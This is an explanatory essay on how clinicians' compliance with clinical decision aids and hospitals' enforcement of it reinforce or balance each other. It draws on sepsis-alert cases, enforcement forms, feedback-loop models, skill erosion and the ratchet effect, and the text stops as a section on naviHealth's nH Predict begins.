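# How clinicians' compliance with decision aids and its enforcement by their organisations feed each other

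## Decision aids, overrides and enforcement in health care

A clinical decision aid is software that gives a doctor or nurse a score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple ones for decades, and most American hospitals now also run predictive models inside their electronic records. Many organisations that give staff these tools also check whether staff act on them. Compliance and enforcement can then affect each other. For example, a hospital where staff already follow nearly every alert may find it easy to make compliance compulsory, and the new rule then increases compliance further.

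### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) gives an account by Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. He was helping out in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to take her to a room, record her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could flood her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine,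 a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

A hospital spokesperson said they could not comment on a specific case, and described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of staff. In an earlier version, an Associated Press report published by Euronews as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the physician switched the patient to a slow infusion of fluids, and there is no mention of dopamine. Both versions seem to rest on Hart's own account, and neither gives the charge nurse's side. In both, an alert led to an order, Hart objected, and his supervisor repeated the order.

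The flag on the screen was an *output*, which is a single score, alert or recommendation from a decision aid. Giving the fluids would have been *compliance*, or acting as the output directs, and the compliance rate is the share of outputs that staff comply with. Hart's refusal was an *override*, a clinician's decision not to act as the output directs. The charge nurse's insistence was *enforcement*, meaning anything an organisation does to make overriding harder or penalise it, from requiring an explanation to dismissing the clinician.

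In this story, the software only showed a flag. The hospital's protocol attached an order for fluids to that flag, and a supervisor held Hart to the order. What counts as compliance therefore depends on what the hospital requires staff to do in response to the software's output. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that policy there requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert a central monitoring team sends them. He estimates that about half are false positives. A nurse there complies by going to look at the patient, even if she then does nothing.

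An *appropriate override* is one that independent reviewers, seeing the whole record, judge to have been right for the patient. Neither account mentions such a review of Hart's decision. The physician's change of treatment is decent evidence that Hart was right, but weaker evidence than a review would be.

### Kinds of decision aid and who receives their outputs

The oldest decision aids apply rules that experts wrote down. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, mention two that nurses know well, the Modified Early Warning Score (for patients whose condition is worsening) and the Braden scale (for the risk of bedsores), which both assign points by fixed criteria. In 2019 and 2020 Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, added more elaborate rules to its electronic record, in the form of decision trees that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions.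 Within a year adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, although other work to improve quality was going on at the same time. The trees covered only a narrow range of the conditions that patients bring to a clinic.

Risk scores come from statistical models trained on past records to detect patterns that tend to precede a bad outcome. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, explained their appeal in an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. If a patient's heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125, a simple threshold sets off an alarm at 125. A model can use the whole climb and combine it with a nurse's typed note about vomiting,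 a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

A drawback of learned models is that the nurse often cannot tell what triggered an alert. She can challenge a written rule by pointing to the criterion that does not fit her patient, but with a learned score she may have nothing to point to, which makes her override harder to defend. Patricia Ball Dunlap, a nursing researcher at the University of Minnesota, argues that nurses who cannot understand why an algorithm flagged a patient will struggle to advocate for that patient. Learned scores can also spread without being accurate. Hospitals across the United States adopted a sepsis model from the records company Epic, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing claimed. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and that its second version performs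 better.

The newest decision aids are built on large language models, which read and write ordinary text. Penda's AI Consult, in the version launched in January 2025, reads the visit record as the clinician fills it in and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red appears as a pop-up that they must view and acknowledge before going on. Other language-model tools respond only when the clinician asks a question. The best known is OpenEvidence, which had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to a JAMA study covered in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*. An employer has less to enforce with these tools, because the clinician decides whether to ask and the answer need not concern a particular patient.

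The person who receives the output is not always the person treating the patient. At Penda the same clinician does both. At Modesto a central team sees the alert first and passes it to bedside staff. In Henderson the flag prompted the charge nurse to give an order before Hart had examined the woman. The charge nurse was working from a screen, and Hart, who could see the catheter, had no power to change the order.

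### Forms of enforcement, from weakest to strongest

Organisations have a fair reason to enforce. Penda's first version of AI Consult ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and reviewers found many cases in which they did not act on feedback that was correct. The later version runs by itself. Across 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it than among those who did not, and the effect grew once Penda began actively pushing clinicians to use it. So some pressure can be good for patients. The forms it takes run roughly in this order:

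1. **Required reason.** The clinician may override but must write down why. In a survey of 202 American nurses in August 2026, which TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes, 57% said they had to produce extra documentation to explain exceptions.

2. **Report card.** The organisation counts what each clinician does with outputs and shows the count to the clinician, to managers or to colleagues. Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2012), in *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management*, visited seven American hospitals and clinic groups between 2007 and 2009. At one, an interviewee said that most physicians used the reminders because they got report cards on their completion rates, and that graphs in the clinics compared one clinic with another. Another interviewee described tracking override rates to find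 out how usable the alerts were. The same count can help to repair the tool or to put pressure on the staff.

3. **Second approval.** Someone else has to agree to the override. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia and was sure that it was wrong. She said that overriding it would have needed a physician's approval, so she drew the blood. The test came back negative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023, also gives the hospital's answer: protocols such as the blood draw are recommended and not required, and a nurse who disagrees should use her judgment and contact the physician. The two accounts of the rule do not match, and for the question of whether staff can overrule the tool, what nurses believe the rule to be probably matters as much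 as its text.

4. **Hard stop.** A screen blocks the clinician from going on until she accepts the output or someone else approves the exception. An ordering system that holds a prescription until a pharmacist releases it would be one, and researchers have tested such screens in trials. AI Consult's red pop-up looks similar but is weaker. After acknowledging it, the clinician can carry on with the original plan.

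5. **Compliance target.** The organisation sets a compliance rate, or a permitted distance from the output, that it expects staff or units to meet. One English rheumatologist told Gavan, Daker-White and colleagues (2019), in *Factors that influence rheumatologists' anti-tumor necrosis factor alpha prescribing decisions*, that the local commissioners had imposed a target of 95% adherence to the guidance of NICE, the national body that recommends treatments. This was one doctor in eleven, speaking in 2015 about one area, and no evidence of a national rule.

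6. **Pay.** Money depends on the measured behaviour. At one of the sites that Ash and colleagues visited, an interviewee said that people would get bonuses if they did certain things and would not if they didn't.

7. **Discipline.** The clinician risks a warning, a suspension or the job. Beebe said she could have faced disciplinary action had she overridden the alert and been wrong. UC Davis said that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless the act is "blatantly against standards of care". National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has campaigned for protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice. An override with that protection, made in good faith, is a *protected override*.

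The order is only a rough guide, because the burden of an override depends on how each organisation runs its procedure. English rheumatologists who wanted to prescribe outside the NICE guidance could file an individual funding request, which is a form of second approval. One told Gavan and colleagues that his area had never refused him. Another described a year of paperwork and hundreds of committees. A modest bonus for compliance would have deterred the second doctor far less than the request procedure.

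The rheumatologists also show how a target can raise the recorded rate without changing practice. NICE's rule allowed the expensive drugs only for patients whose disease score reached 5.1 on two occasions a month apart. The doctors worked out the score themselves, without a decision aid, and several thought the cut-off excluded patients who needed treatment. They described stopping a patient's steroids to push the score up, or measuring during a flare. One said that most people make the numbers up to keep the commissioners happy. These doctors were overriding the rule and hiding it behind records that showed compliance.

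### Who does the enforcing

In Hart's case, a charge nurse enforced compliance. For other clinicians, a quality department audits records and asks about exceptions, or a colleague acts as gatekeeper. In one English unit, the specialist nurse sent any referral with a score below 5.1 straight back to the consultant.

These people are often under pressure from a payer. The English commissioners paid for hospital care in their areas, and the rheumatologists who saw them as enforcers also tended to describe stricter checks inside their own hospitals. In the United States, Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, puts similar outside pressure on hospitals. A vendor's case study on the American Hospital Association website credits an AI triage tool and a nurse-led protocol with raising one California hospital's SEP-1 compliance from 54% to 90%. Those figures measure compliance with SEP-1, not with the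 tool's outputs, but a manager who has to meet SEP-1 has a good reason to insist that clinicians follow the tool.

Regulators can require staff to follow a standard, but they can also require a clinician to check the machine's output. Courts are involved last, when a patient sues and a judge or jury decides whether the clinician's care fell below the professional standard. A clinician can worry about that judgment after overriding a correct alert or following a wrong one. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to adopt new AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. Nurses in that situation probably feel safer following the output.

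### Loops and automation bias

Compliance and enforcement can form a loop, in which a change in one affects the other, which then affects the first. In a *reinforcing loop*, the initial change leads to more change in the same direction. When a microphone is close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the loudspeaker plays the hum louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the hum becomes a howl at the limit of the amplifier's output. In a *balancing loop*, the initial change leads to a change in the opposite direction. When a room cools, the thermostat turns the heating on, and when the room has warmed up, the thermostat turns it off. A reinforcing loop can be harmful, and it can amplify a decrease as well as an increase.

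Clinicians in the Wall Street Journal report warned that staff who face penalties for overriding the tool will begin to rely on it more heavily, which means that enforcement would raise compliance. Higher compliance could in turn lead to stricter enforcement, creating a reinforcing loop. When nearly everyone follows the alert, a rare override may look like a lapse, and a strict rule may seem to have no drawbacks.

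A balancing loop is just as conceivable. UC Davis Health piloted a chest sensor called BioButton for about a year, during which Beebe often followed up alarms without finding a problem. The organisation then declined to adopt the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. If the nurses' complaints contributed to that decision, the burden of the alerts led to fewer alerts.

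Compliance can be high without any enforcement because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Beebe, by contrast, had checked and disagreed, but complied because she thought she had to. A compliance report would count her the same as a nurse who never looked at the patient, although that nurse needs better training and Beebe needs a different rule.

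### The clinician as the safeguard

Hospitals usually say they can use an imperfect model safely because a clinician has the last word. St. Rose, Kaiser Permanente and UC Davis all told reporters some version of this, and Penda made it a design principle of AI Consult. In AI safety this arrangement is called human oversight, meaning that a person can check the system and overrule it before its errors cause harm. It is sensible when the person has information that the model lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, points out that the models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions.

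Clinicians can catch a decision aid's errors only if they notice them and are free to act on them. Automation bias makes them less likely to notice an error, and punishment for wrong overrides makes them less likely to act on one, even when they are nearly certain. Suppose a nurse is right nine times in ten when she thinks an alert is wrong, and her hospital disciplines wrong overrides but never questions needless compliance. If she overrides ten such alerts, she can expect one disciplinary meeting. If she instead orders the ten blood tests they call for, nine will be pointless but she won't be disciplined, so most people in her position would order the tests.

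The hospital also loses information when staff stop overriding a tool. Overrides are one way it can learn that the tool is making mistakes, and without them the log of a bad tool starts to look like that of a good one. Hart's objection changed the treatment only because a physician happened to hear it.

Some programmes openly plan to remove the clinician. Utah lets a chatbot from the company Doctronic evaluate patients and recommend renewals for nearly 200 drugs, and the state planned to phase out physician review of each case. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that the state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after its launch, called for its immediate suspension. The board could object because the state had disclosed its plan. A hospital that punishes clinicians for overriding a decision aid loses much of the protection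 that clinician review provides, but its written policy can still say that the clinician decides.

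## Tracing how compliance and enforcement strengthen or weaken each other

Researchers have mostly studied how enforcement affects compliance separately from how compliance affects enforcement, often in factories, offices or laboratories. The evidence that pressure changes behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that managers respond to high compliance by adding pressure.

### Why enforcement raises compliance

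One reason is that following a rule gives people a defence. *Organizations* (James March and Herbert Simon, 1958) describes a version of this taken from the sociologist Robert Merton. An organisation that wants predictable behaviour gives its staff rules. Staff find decisions made by the rules easy to defend, so they apply the rules even where they fit badly. Clients complain, which makes staff more anxious to have a defence, and they hold to the rules more tightly.

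A nurse who acts on a sepsis alert has this kind of defence, but she gives it up if she overrides the alert. Her position is worst where the hospital relies on her to catch the tool's mistakes but makes it hard for her to act on them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about this type of oversight, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it.

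A nurse whose hospital disciplines wrong overrides but never questions needless compliance has good reason to order the pointless blood tests. Some simple algebra shows what happens when the blame is less one-sided. Suppose a clinician believes that an output is wrong, and the chance that she is right is *p*. If she overrides and turns out to be mistaken, she suffers blame *B*. If she complies and the output turns out to be wrong, she suffers a smaller amount *b*, because she can point to the tool. Overriding also costs her time and trouble, *T*. For her own sake, she should override only when

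*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *B* + *T*.

If overriding takes no extra time, *p* must be greater than *B*/(*B* + *b*). When both mistakes bring equal blame, she overrides whenever she is more likely right than wrong. If a mistaken override brings nine times as much blame as mistaken compliance, she needs to be more than 90% sure. If overriding also takes extra time, and that burden is half the size of *b*, the threshold rises to 95%.

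The formula leaves out clinicians' concern for their patients, which is presumably why Adam Hart refused to give the fluids. But it does show how an organisation can suppress overrides without punishing many people, just by treating the two kinds of mistake differently. The courts may add to the difference, since a doctor can fear a malpractice suit more than anything her employer might do.

Patients sometimes benefit when clinicians need more justification to override an alert than to follow it. Untreated sepsis can kill and an unnecessary blood test does little harm, so a hospital should want a nurse to be very sure before she ignores an alert that asks only for the test. It should require much less certainty to override an alert that calls for litres of fluid in someone whose kidneys are failing. A hospital can't set both standards with a single penalty for all wrong overrides.

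Having to explain overrides can discourage even clinicians who fear no one from overriding, because explanations take time. If each explanation takes two minutes and a nurse would otherwise override fifteen outputs in a shift, explaining them all takes half an hour. Some outputs, though, take longer to follow than to ignore. For example, dismissing an alert is quicker than walking to the bedside. In these cases, requiring an explanation cancels an existing temptation to ignore the tool, and whether that helps depends on how often the tool is right.

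Laboratory evidence supports the general claim that people behave differently when someone is checking. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) reports four studies. In the first, 182 people played a repeated game in pairs. In each round the first player had five points and could send any number of them to the second. The experimenters multiplied the sent points by four, and the second player chose how many to return. In monitored rounds the first player learned straight away how many points had come back, and in the others only at the end of the experiment. Second players who knew in advance which rounds were monitored cooperated in those rounds and exploited their partners in the rest.

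The experiment is good evidence that monitoring raises compliance while it lasts. It is weaker evidence of how much it would change a nurse's compliance, because those players had no professional duties and no patients. The experiment also suggests that a compliance rate measured under enforcement poorly predicts what staff would do without it.

Enforcement may also make clinicians check less carefully. In *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted*, Abraham and Krcal (2026) divided responsibility for a manager's earnings unequally between two workers, without changing either worker's wage. Workers with the smaller share put in less effort when the manager had assigned it than when a random device had. Workers put in more effort when the manager had deliberately given them the larger share, but this effect was smaller and less reliable. If clinicians react in the same way, a nurse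 who takes an enforcement policy as a sign that the hospital does not trust her judgement may stop using her judgement, and comply more often because she no longer examines the aid's output. This is an inference, as the experiment did not involve a decision aid.

### Compliance hides the tool's errors

High compliance can make stricter enforcement look safe. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 alerts in a month and 50 of them call for the wrong treatment. When staff feel free to override alerts, they override 40 of these 50, and the log records each override for review. Then the hospital starts punishing wrong overrides, and staff override only 5 of the 50. The tool is as bad as before, but the log now contains 5 correct overrides instead of 40. A manager reading it could reasonably conclude that the tool has improved and that compulsory compliance would do almost no harm.

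Whether compliance hides the errors depends on what complying involves. When Melissa Beebe drew blood for an alert that she disbelieved, the test came back negative, so her hospital could have recorded a false alarm even though she hadn't overridden it. Errors are harder to detect when complying means giving fluids or drugs. If a patient with kidney failure gets fluids because of an alert and her lungs fill, her doctors may blame the kidney failure. If a patient without sepsis gets antibiotics and recovers, as she would have anyway, she may count as one of the tool's successes.

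Even a manager who sees no errors need not react by enforcing harder. She might just as well leave a quiet tool alone.

### Targets tighten once staff meet them

Economists use the term *ratchet effect* for targets that go up when people meet them and do not come down again. Joseph Berliner described it in Soviet factories, where a manager who beat this year's plan could expect a bigger plan next year. In a simple version, the organisation adds to the old target a fixed fraction, λ, of the amount by which staff beat it:

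new target = old target + λ × (result − old target).

Suppose a hospital sets a compliance target of 80%, and clinicians aim four points above the current target to be safe. If λ is one half, each quarterly review raises the target by two points. After eight reviews the target is 96%, although no one ever decided that 96% was right. Each increase looked reasonable because staff had exceeded the previous target.

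Problems begin when the compliance target exceeds the tool's accuracy. If 8% of outputs are wrong, staff cannot reach 96% compliance without following at least half of the wrong ones. The same can happen with a target that limits how far staff may depart from a prediction. NaviHealth, a company managing nursing-home stays for insurers, tightened a target of this kind.

Clinicians who expect a tighter target have a reason to stay only just above the present one, much as Soviet managers learned to hold back production so that planners would not raise the quota. This restraint slows the ratchet, but the effect is probably weaker in a hospital with individual report cards, because a doctor who keeps her own rate low to protect her colleagues takes all the blame herself and barely moves the average from which managers set the target.

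The ratchet is well documented in production, where output and quotas are easy to count. To identify it in a hospital, a researcher would need to know when and why the hospital changed a target each time. A rising target alone would not be enough evidence, because the hospital might have raised it after improving the tool.

### A few remaining overriders are easy to police

A quality department can look into every override when overrides are rare, but not when they are common. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, worked out what follows from this for crime, where the capacity to punish is also limited.

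Mark Kleiman's own summary of the model, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), uses two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15. The authorities can punish only one person per round. If Al alone breaks the rule, he is certain to pay $15, so he would rather comply. If both break it, each has a 50% chance of punishment, so breaking the rule has an expected cost of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. Each man therefore wants to do whatever the other does. When Al moves first, he breaks the rule because he can predict that Bob will follow him, and the round ends with two violations and one punishment.

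If the authorities could punish both men, neither would break the rule, and the authorities would punish no one. If they can punish only one, they can get the same result by announcing that they will punish Al if both break the rule. Al then complies, so Bob is certain to be punished if he breaks the rule, and he complies too.

The same reasoning gives a tipping point in a hospital. Suppose 100 clinicians each decide once a month whether to override an output they dislike. As before, a clinician loses 10 by complying and 15 if penalised. The quality department can pursue 20 overrides a month, so if *V* clinicians override, each faces a 20/*V* chance of a penalty, or certainty when *V* is 20 or less. Overriding is worthwhile only when 15 × 20/*V* is less than 10, which means *V* is above 30.

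| Overrides this month | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost of overriding | What clinicians do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 3 | Keep overriding |
| 40 | 50% | 7.5 | More of them override |
| 30 | 67% | 10 | Either choice costs the same |
| 25 | 80% | 12 | Fewer of them override |
| 10 | 100% | 15 | Nearly all comply |

Monthly overrides climb towards 100 if they start above 30 and fall towards zero if they start below it. Both extremes are stable with the same clinicians, tool and quality department. A temporary push can move the hospital from one to the other. If the hospital borrows enough staff to pursue 70 overrides a month, the expected cost of overriding rises to 10.5 even when everyone overrides, and clinicians start to comply. Once overrides fall below 30, the hospital no longer needs the extra staff to keep compliance high.

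A hospital can also reach that state by calling in the clinician with the highest override rate each month. No one wants to be that clinician, so everyone overrides less. The hospital could then truthfully say that it has never disciplined anyone for an override, even though its staff are deterred from overriding.

Kleiman was writing about crime, so he regarded the low-violation state as the good one. He offered a probation programme called HOPE and a drug crackdown in High Point as signs that enforcers can use the principle. With a decision aid, however, violations include appropriate overrides, and the model applies equally when the tool is bad. The model also assumes that people weigh only the costs to themselves and don't care about the rule itself. Hart would not fit that assumption. A few clinicians like him could keep overriding at any penalty, even with the quality department's full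 attention on them. The tipping point is therefore a prediction for hospitals, which the programmes Kleiman mentioned cannot confirm.

### Unaided skill fades

A clinician who rarely works without the decision aid may become worse at judging when it is wrong. If so, her overrides would become less accurate, and a hospital that audited them would have good reason to restrict them.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

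Lost skill is the obvious explanation, but there are others. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that an observational study like this cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so their doctors may have been hurried. The study covered only about three months on each side of the change, which is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. Perhaps they had got used to a machine pointing things out and searched less hard without it. This would be nearly as worrying as lost skill for a hospital that relies on them to catch what the machine misses, although easier to reverse.

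*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes a slower case, at a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. The accountants gradually paid less attention to what the software was doing, kept up their own knowledge less and checked its results less. Neither they nor their managers noticed the loss until after the firm stopped using the software and people had to do the work themselves. The study covers only one firm and reconstructs events afterwards, but it does follow a loop over time. Reliance bred complacency, complacency weakened skill, and weaker skill increased reliance, all without any enforcement.

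An organisation can also end up in the same place knowingly. Gan and Gan model one that chooses how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice, given an automated checker that helps them find errors but sometimes fails. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal running and the one with the worst detects 86.8%. When the checker first fails, the former detects 21.5% and the latter 75.0%. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods as people retrain.

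Their model concerns a checker that everyone knows is not working. A decision aid that is running but wrong is harder to deal with, because no one tells the clinician that she now needs to use her own judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also argues that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, and that developers who train models on human feedback may then reinforce the weakened oversight. A hospital that retrained its decision aid on the choices of clinicians who had been following it would run a similar risk.

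None of these works shows a hospital tightening enforcement because its clinicians' overrides had got worse, so that step is an inference. At first, stricter enforcement should raise the share of overrides that are right, because penalties discourage the ones clinicians are least sure about. If reviewers instead find that a smaller share is appropriate after enforcement tightens, one likely cause is that clinicians' skill has faded. Another is that the tool has improved and there is less to object to.

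### Managers credit their own pressure

If compliance rises after a hospital starts enforcing it, managers have to decide whether the pressure was necessary, and an experiment suggests that they will tend to think so. In *Surveillance and Trust* (1958), the psychologist Lloyd Strickland had participants supervise two subordinates, who were part of the set-up. The two did similar work, but the participant monitored one more than the other. Schweitzer and colleagues report that participants came to trust the less monitored subordinate more. According to Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, when participants could choose whom to watch more closely on a second task, they chose the one they had already been monitoring more.

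Good work from people who are being watched is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than good work from people who aren't, because the watching might explain it. But it is a mistake to treat this lack of evidence as a sign that they can't be trusted. A hospital manager whose nurses have 97% compliance under threat of discipline faces this problem. She has never seen what they would do without the threat, so removing it may feel reckless.

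Schweitzer and colleagues found something close to the opposite. In their game, first players who saw good behaviour in monitored rounds took it as a sign of good character and then trusted their partners too much in unmonitored rounds. The results may differ because Strickland's supervisors could compare a closely watched worker with one they had mostly left alone, while Schweitzer's players saw only a single partner's run of good results. If so, a manager who compares a unit under enforcement with one without it would become attached to enforcement, while a manager who looks only at one unit's good figures might relax it. No one seems to have tested this with decision aids.

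Managers may also overrate work they were involved in. Stanford GSB (1997) describes an experiment by Pfeffer, Robert Cialdini and two doctoral students, in which 282 MBA students believed that some of them were managers and others subordinates in designing a wristwatch advertisement, when in fact all were managers. The more control they felt they had over the task, the more highly they rated the advertisement, their own managerial ability and the subordinate. The higher rating of the subordinate does not fit with the distrust in Strickland's study, but both results would make a manager inclined to keep supervising.

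Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, interviewed 56 people in an American carmaker's electronic components division and traced how such beliefs can build up. Production first falls short because of faults in the process, such as badly maintained machines. Managers cannot easily see those faults, but they can see the workers, so they conclude that the workers are not trying hard enough and increase the pressure. The workers respond by skipping maintenance and training. Production rises at once, which seems to prove the managers right. Months later the neglected machines break down, production falls, and the managers decide that the workers are slacking again.

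One project manager said that when his part of a prototype fell behind, his boss made him phone every hour with a report. The team was already working around the clock, and the calls took up time it needed. But the team soon solved the problem, and the boss took this as proof that he had been right to step in.

The hospital equivalent might start with slow treatment of sepsis. Suppose the cause is a slow laboratory, but managers blame nurses for ignoring alerts and begin to discipline them. The nurses drop other work to answer every alert within minutes. Treatment times improve a little, and the managers conclude that the nurses had been ignoring alerts. Some weeks later, more patients have bedsores because nurses have had less time to turn them, but no one connects the bedsores to the discipline over alerts.

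Repenning and Sterman expect this error to be most likely where the benefits of fixing the process are slow to arrive, many other things change in the meantime, and staff are already fully occupied. A busy ward often meets all these conditions. They acknowledge that they studied two projects in one company, largely through people's memories. One of the projects also shows that managers can stop making the error. It cut the average manufacturing time from about fifteen days to less than one, and results appeared within months, before anyone lost patience. Managers involved attributed its success partly to having stopped blaming the workers.

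An older theory explains why managers may tighten enforcement even when staff are following the rules. Alvin Gouldner studied a gypsum mine and factory in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), and March and Simon turned his account into a causal diagram. Management introduces general rules partly to avoid friction, since workers resent a written rule less than a personal order from the boss. But workers also learn from the rules the least they can get away with. Some do only that, performance falls short of what management wanted, and supervisors watch more closely. Close supervision makes the boss's power obvious again, so the friction returns and management introduces more rules.

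This could happen in a hospital that requires nurses to acknowledge every alert within ten minutes. The nurses might acknowledge every alert on time, sometimes without going to see the patient, while deaths from sepsis do not fall. Management might then require a bedside check, a form to prove it and perhaps an audit of the forms. Enforcement would grow even though the nurses had complied fully at every stage, because compliance alone had not reduced deaths. Gouldner's evidence comes from a mine and a factory more than seventy years ago, so his account is a well-developed hypothesis when applied to a hospital ward.

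### What pushes back

Several things counteract the tendency of compliance and enforcement to strengthen each other. Without them, all hospitals with decision aids would drift towards total compliance. Whether a change in either one grows or dies out depends on how large the change is after one pass around the feedback loop, relative to its original size (the loop gain).

Managers tend to shift their attention to other problems once compliance is high. March and Simon argued that organisations look for new courses of action mainly when they are dissatisfied with the present one. A quality department that has reached its sepsis target will probably turn to falls or infections. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that managers' limited attention constrains any monitoring system, and that supervisors in most call centres listen to only a small fraction of calls. Report cards may keep arriving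 after people have stopped discussing them, and staff would soon notice. Clinicians would then stop following the tool if they had complied only out of fear, unless they had since come to agree with it. It is hard to predict how quickly compliance would slip.

Staff also find ways around enforcement. In the carmaker's plants, managers judged supervisors each day on how fully their workers were used. If the schedule required 700 units and the line could make 800, supervisors made 800 and quietly built up a stock of parts to keep the line busy. In product development, engineers reported stages as complete when they were not, and colleagues nicknamed the weekly review the "liar's club". The English rheumatologists did much the same when they adjusted disease scores to satisfy their commissioners.

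A workaround's effect on the loop depends on whether managers discover it. While it stays hidden, staff keep some freedom in practice, but the recorded compliance rate is false and may even justify a tighter target. Once managers discover it, they have proof that staff cannot be trusted, which can lead them to increase enforcement. Repenning and Sterman describe this happening in the carmaker's plants. The secret stocks slowed production, the poor results led managers to watch supervisors more closely, and this gave the supervisors more reason to hide what they were doing.

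Finally, inspectors check less when there are few violations to find. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to check. Suppose a careless override saves a clinician 10 minutes, but she must spend 100 minutes in retraining if she is caught. She gains from carelessness if the chance of a review is below 10%. Suppose also that a review takes the quality department 30 minutes, and that the department considers catching a careless override worth 150 minutes of its time. Reviewing is then worthwhile only if more than 20% of overrides are careless.

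Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the department reviews every override, clinicians stop being careless and the reviews become a waste of time, but if it reviews none, clinicians benefit from being careless. The only balance is at the two thresholds, where 20% of overrides are careless and the department reviews 10% of all overrides. A balancing loop maintains the 20% rate. If carelessness drops below it, the department cuts its reviews, carelessness becomes worthwhile again, and the rate recovers.

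In this game, a larger penalty does not reduce carelessness in the long run, a result the political scientist George Tsebelis made well known. If the penalty doubles to 200 minutes, a 5% chance of review is enough to deter clinicians, so the department reviews half as many overrides. The careless share stays at 20% because it depends on what the department gains and loses by reviewing, which has not changed.

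When the two sides adjust gradually, they may never reach the balance. In *Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists’ Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies*, a simulation with fixed penalties, violation and enforcement rates rose and fell in regular cycles. With the lowest of three penalties, violations fluctuated around 38% and enforcement around 83%; with the highest, they fluctuated around 25% and 50%. The heavier penalty reduced violations, contrary to the simple game, so Tsebelis's result depends on what the enforcers stand to gain. These results come from equations; in a hospital, the same pattern would appear as audits and overrides rising and falling alternately over several years.

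The inspection game and Kleiman and Kilmer's model make similar assumptions about potential offenders but reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about the enforcer. In Kleiman and Kilmer's model, the capacity to punish stays the same, so each remaining offender gets more attention as others start to comply. In the inspection game, the enforcer cuts back when offences become rare. A hospital can tell which model is closer to its own case by checking what its reviewers do after a quarter with few overrides. If they keep reading override logs full time, they will scrutinise the few remaining overriders closely, but overrides will probably rise again if the reviewers move to another project.

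Software can remove both limits. A hard stop needs no reviewers, so it can block a thousand overrides a month as easily as ten, and the hospital frees no staff by switching it off when overrides become rare. It can keep blocking clinicians long after the people who installed it have moved to other work.

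## Recognising a tightening target: the naviHealth length-of-stay case

naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home stays for insurers, is probably the clearest public example of a tightening compliance target in health care. Its staff worked with nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will stay. Most of what the public knows about the target comes from a 2023 series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They drew on internal documents and on former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, which has owned naviHealth since 2020, denies that the software decides who gets care.

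### What nH Predict estimates and who uses it

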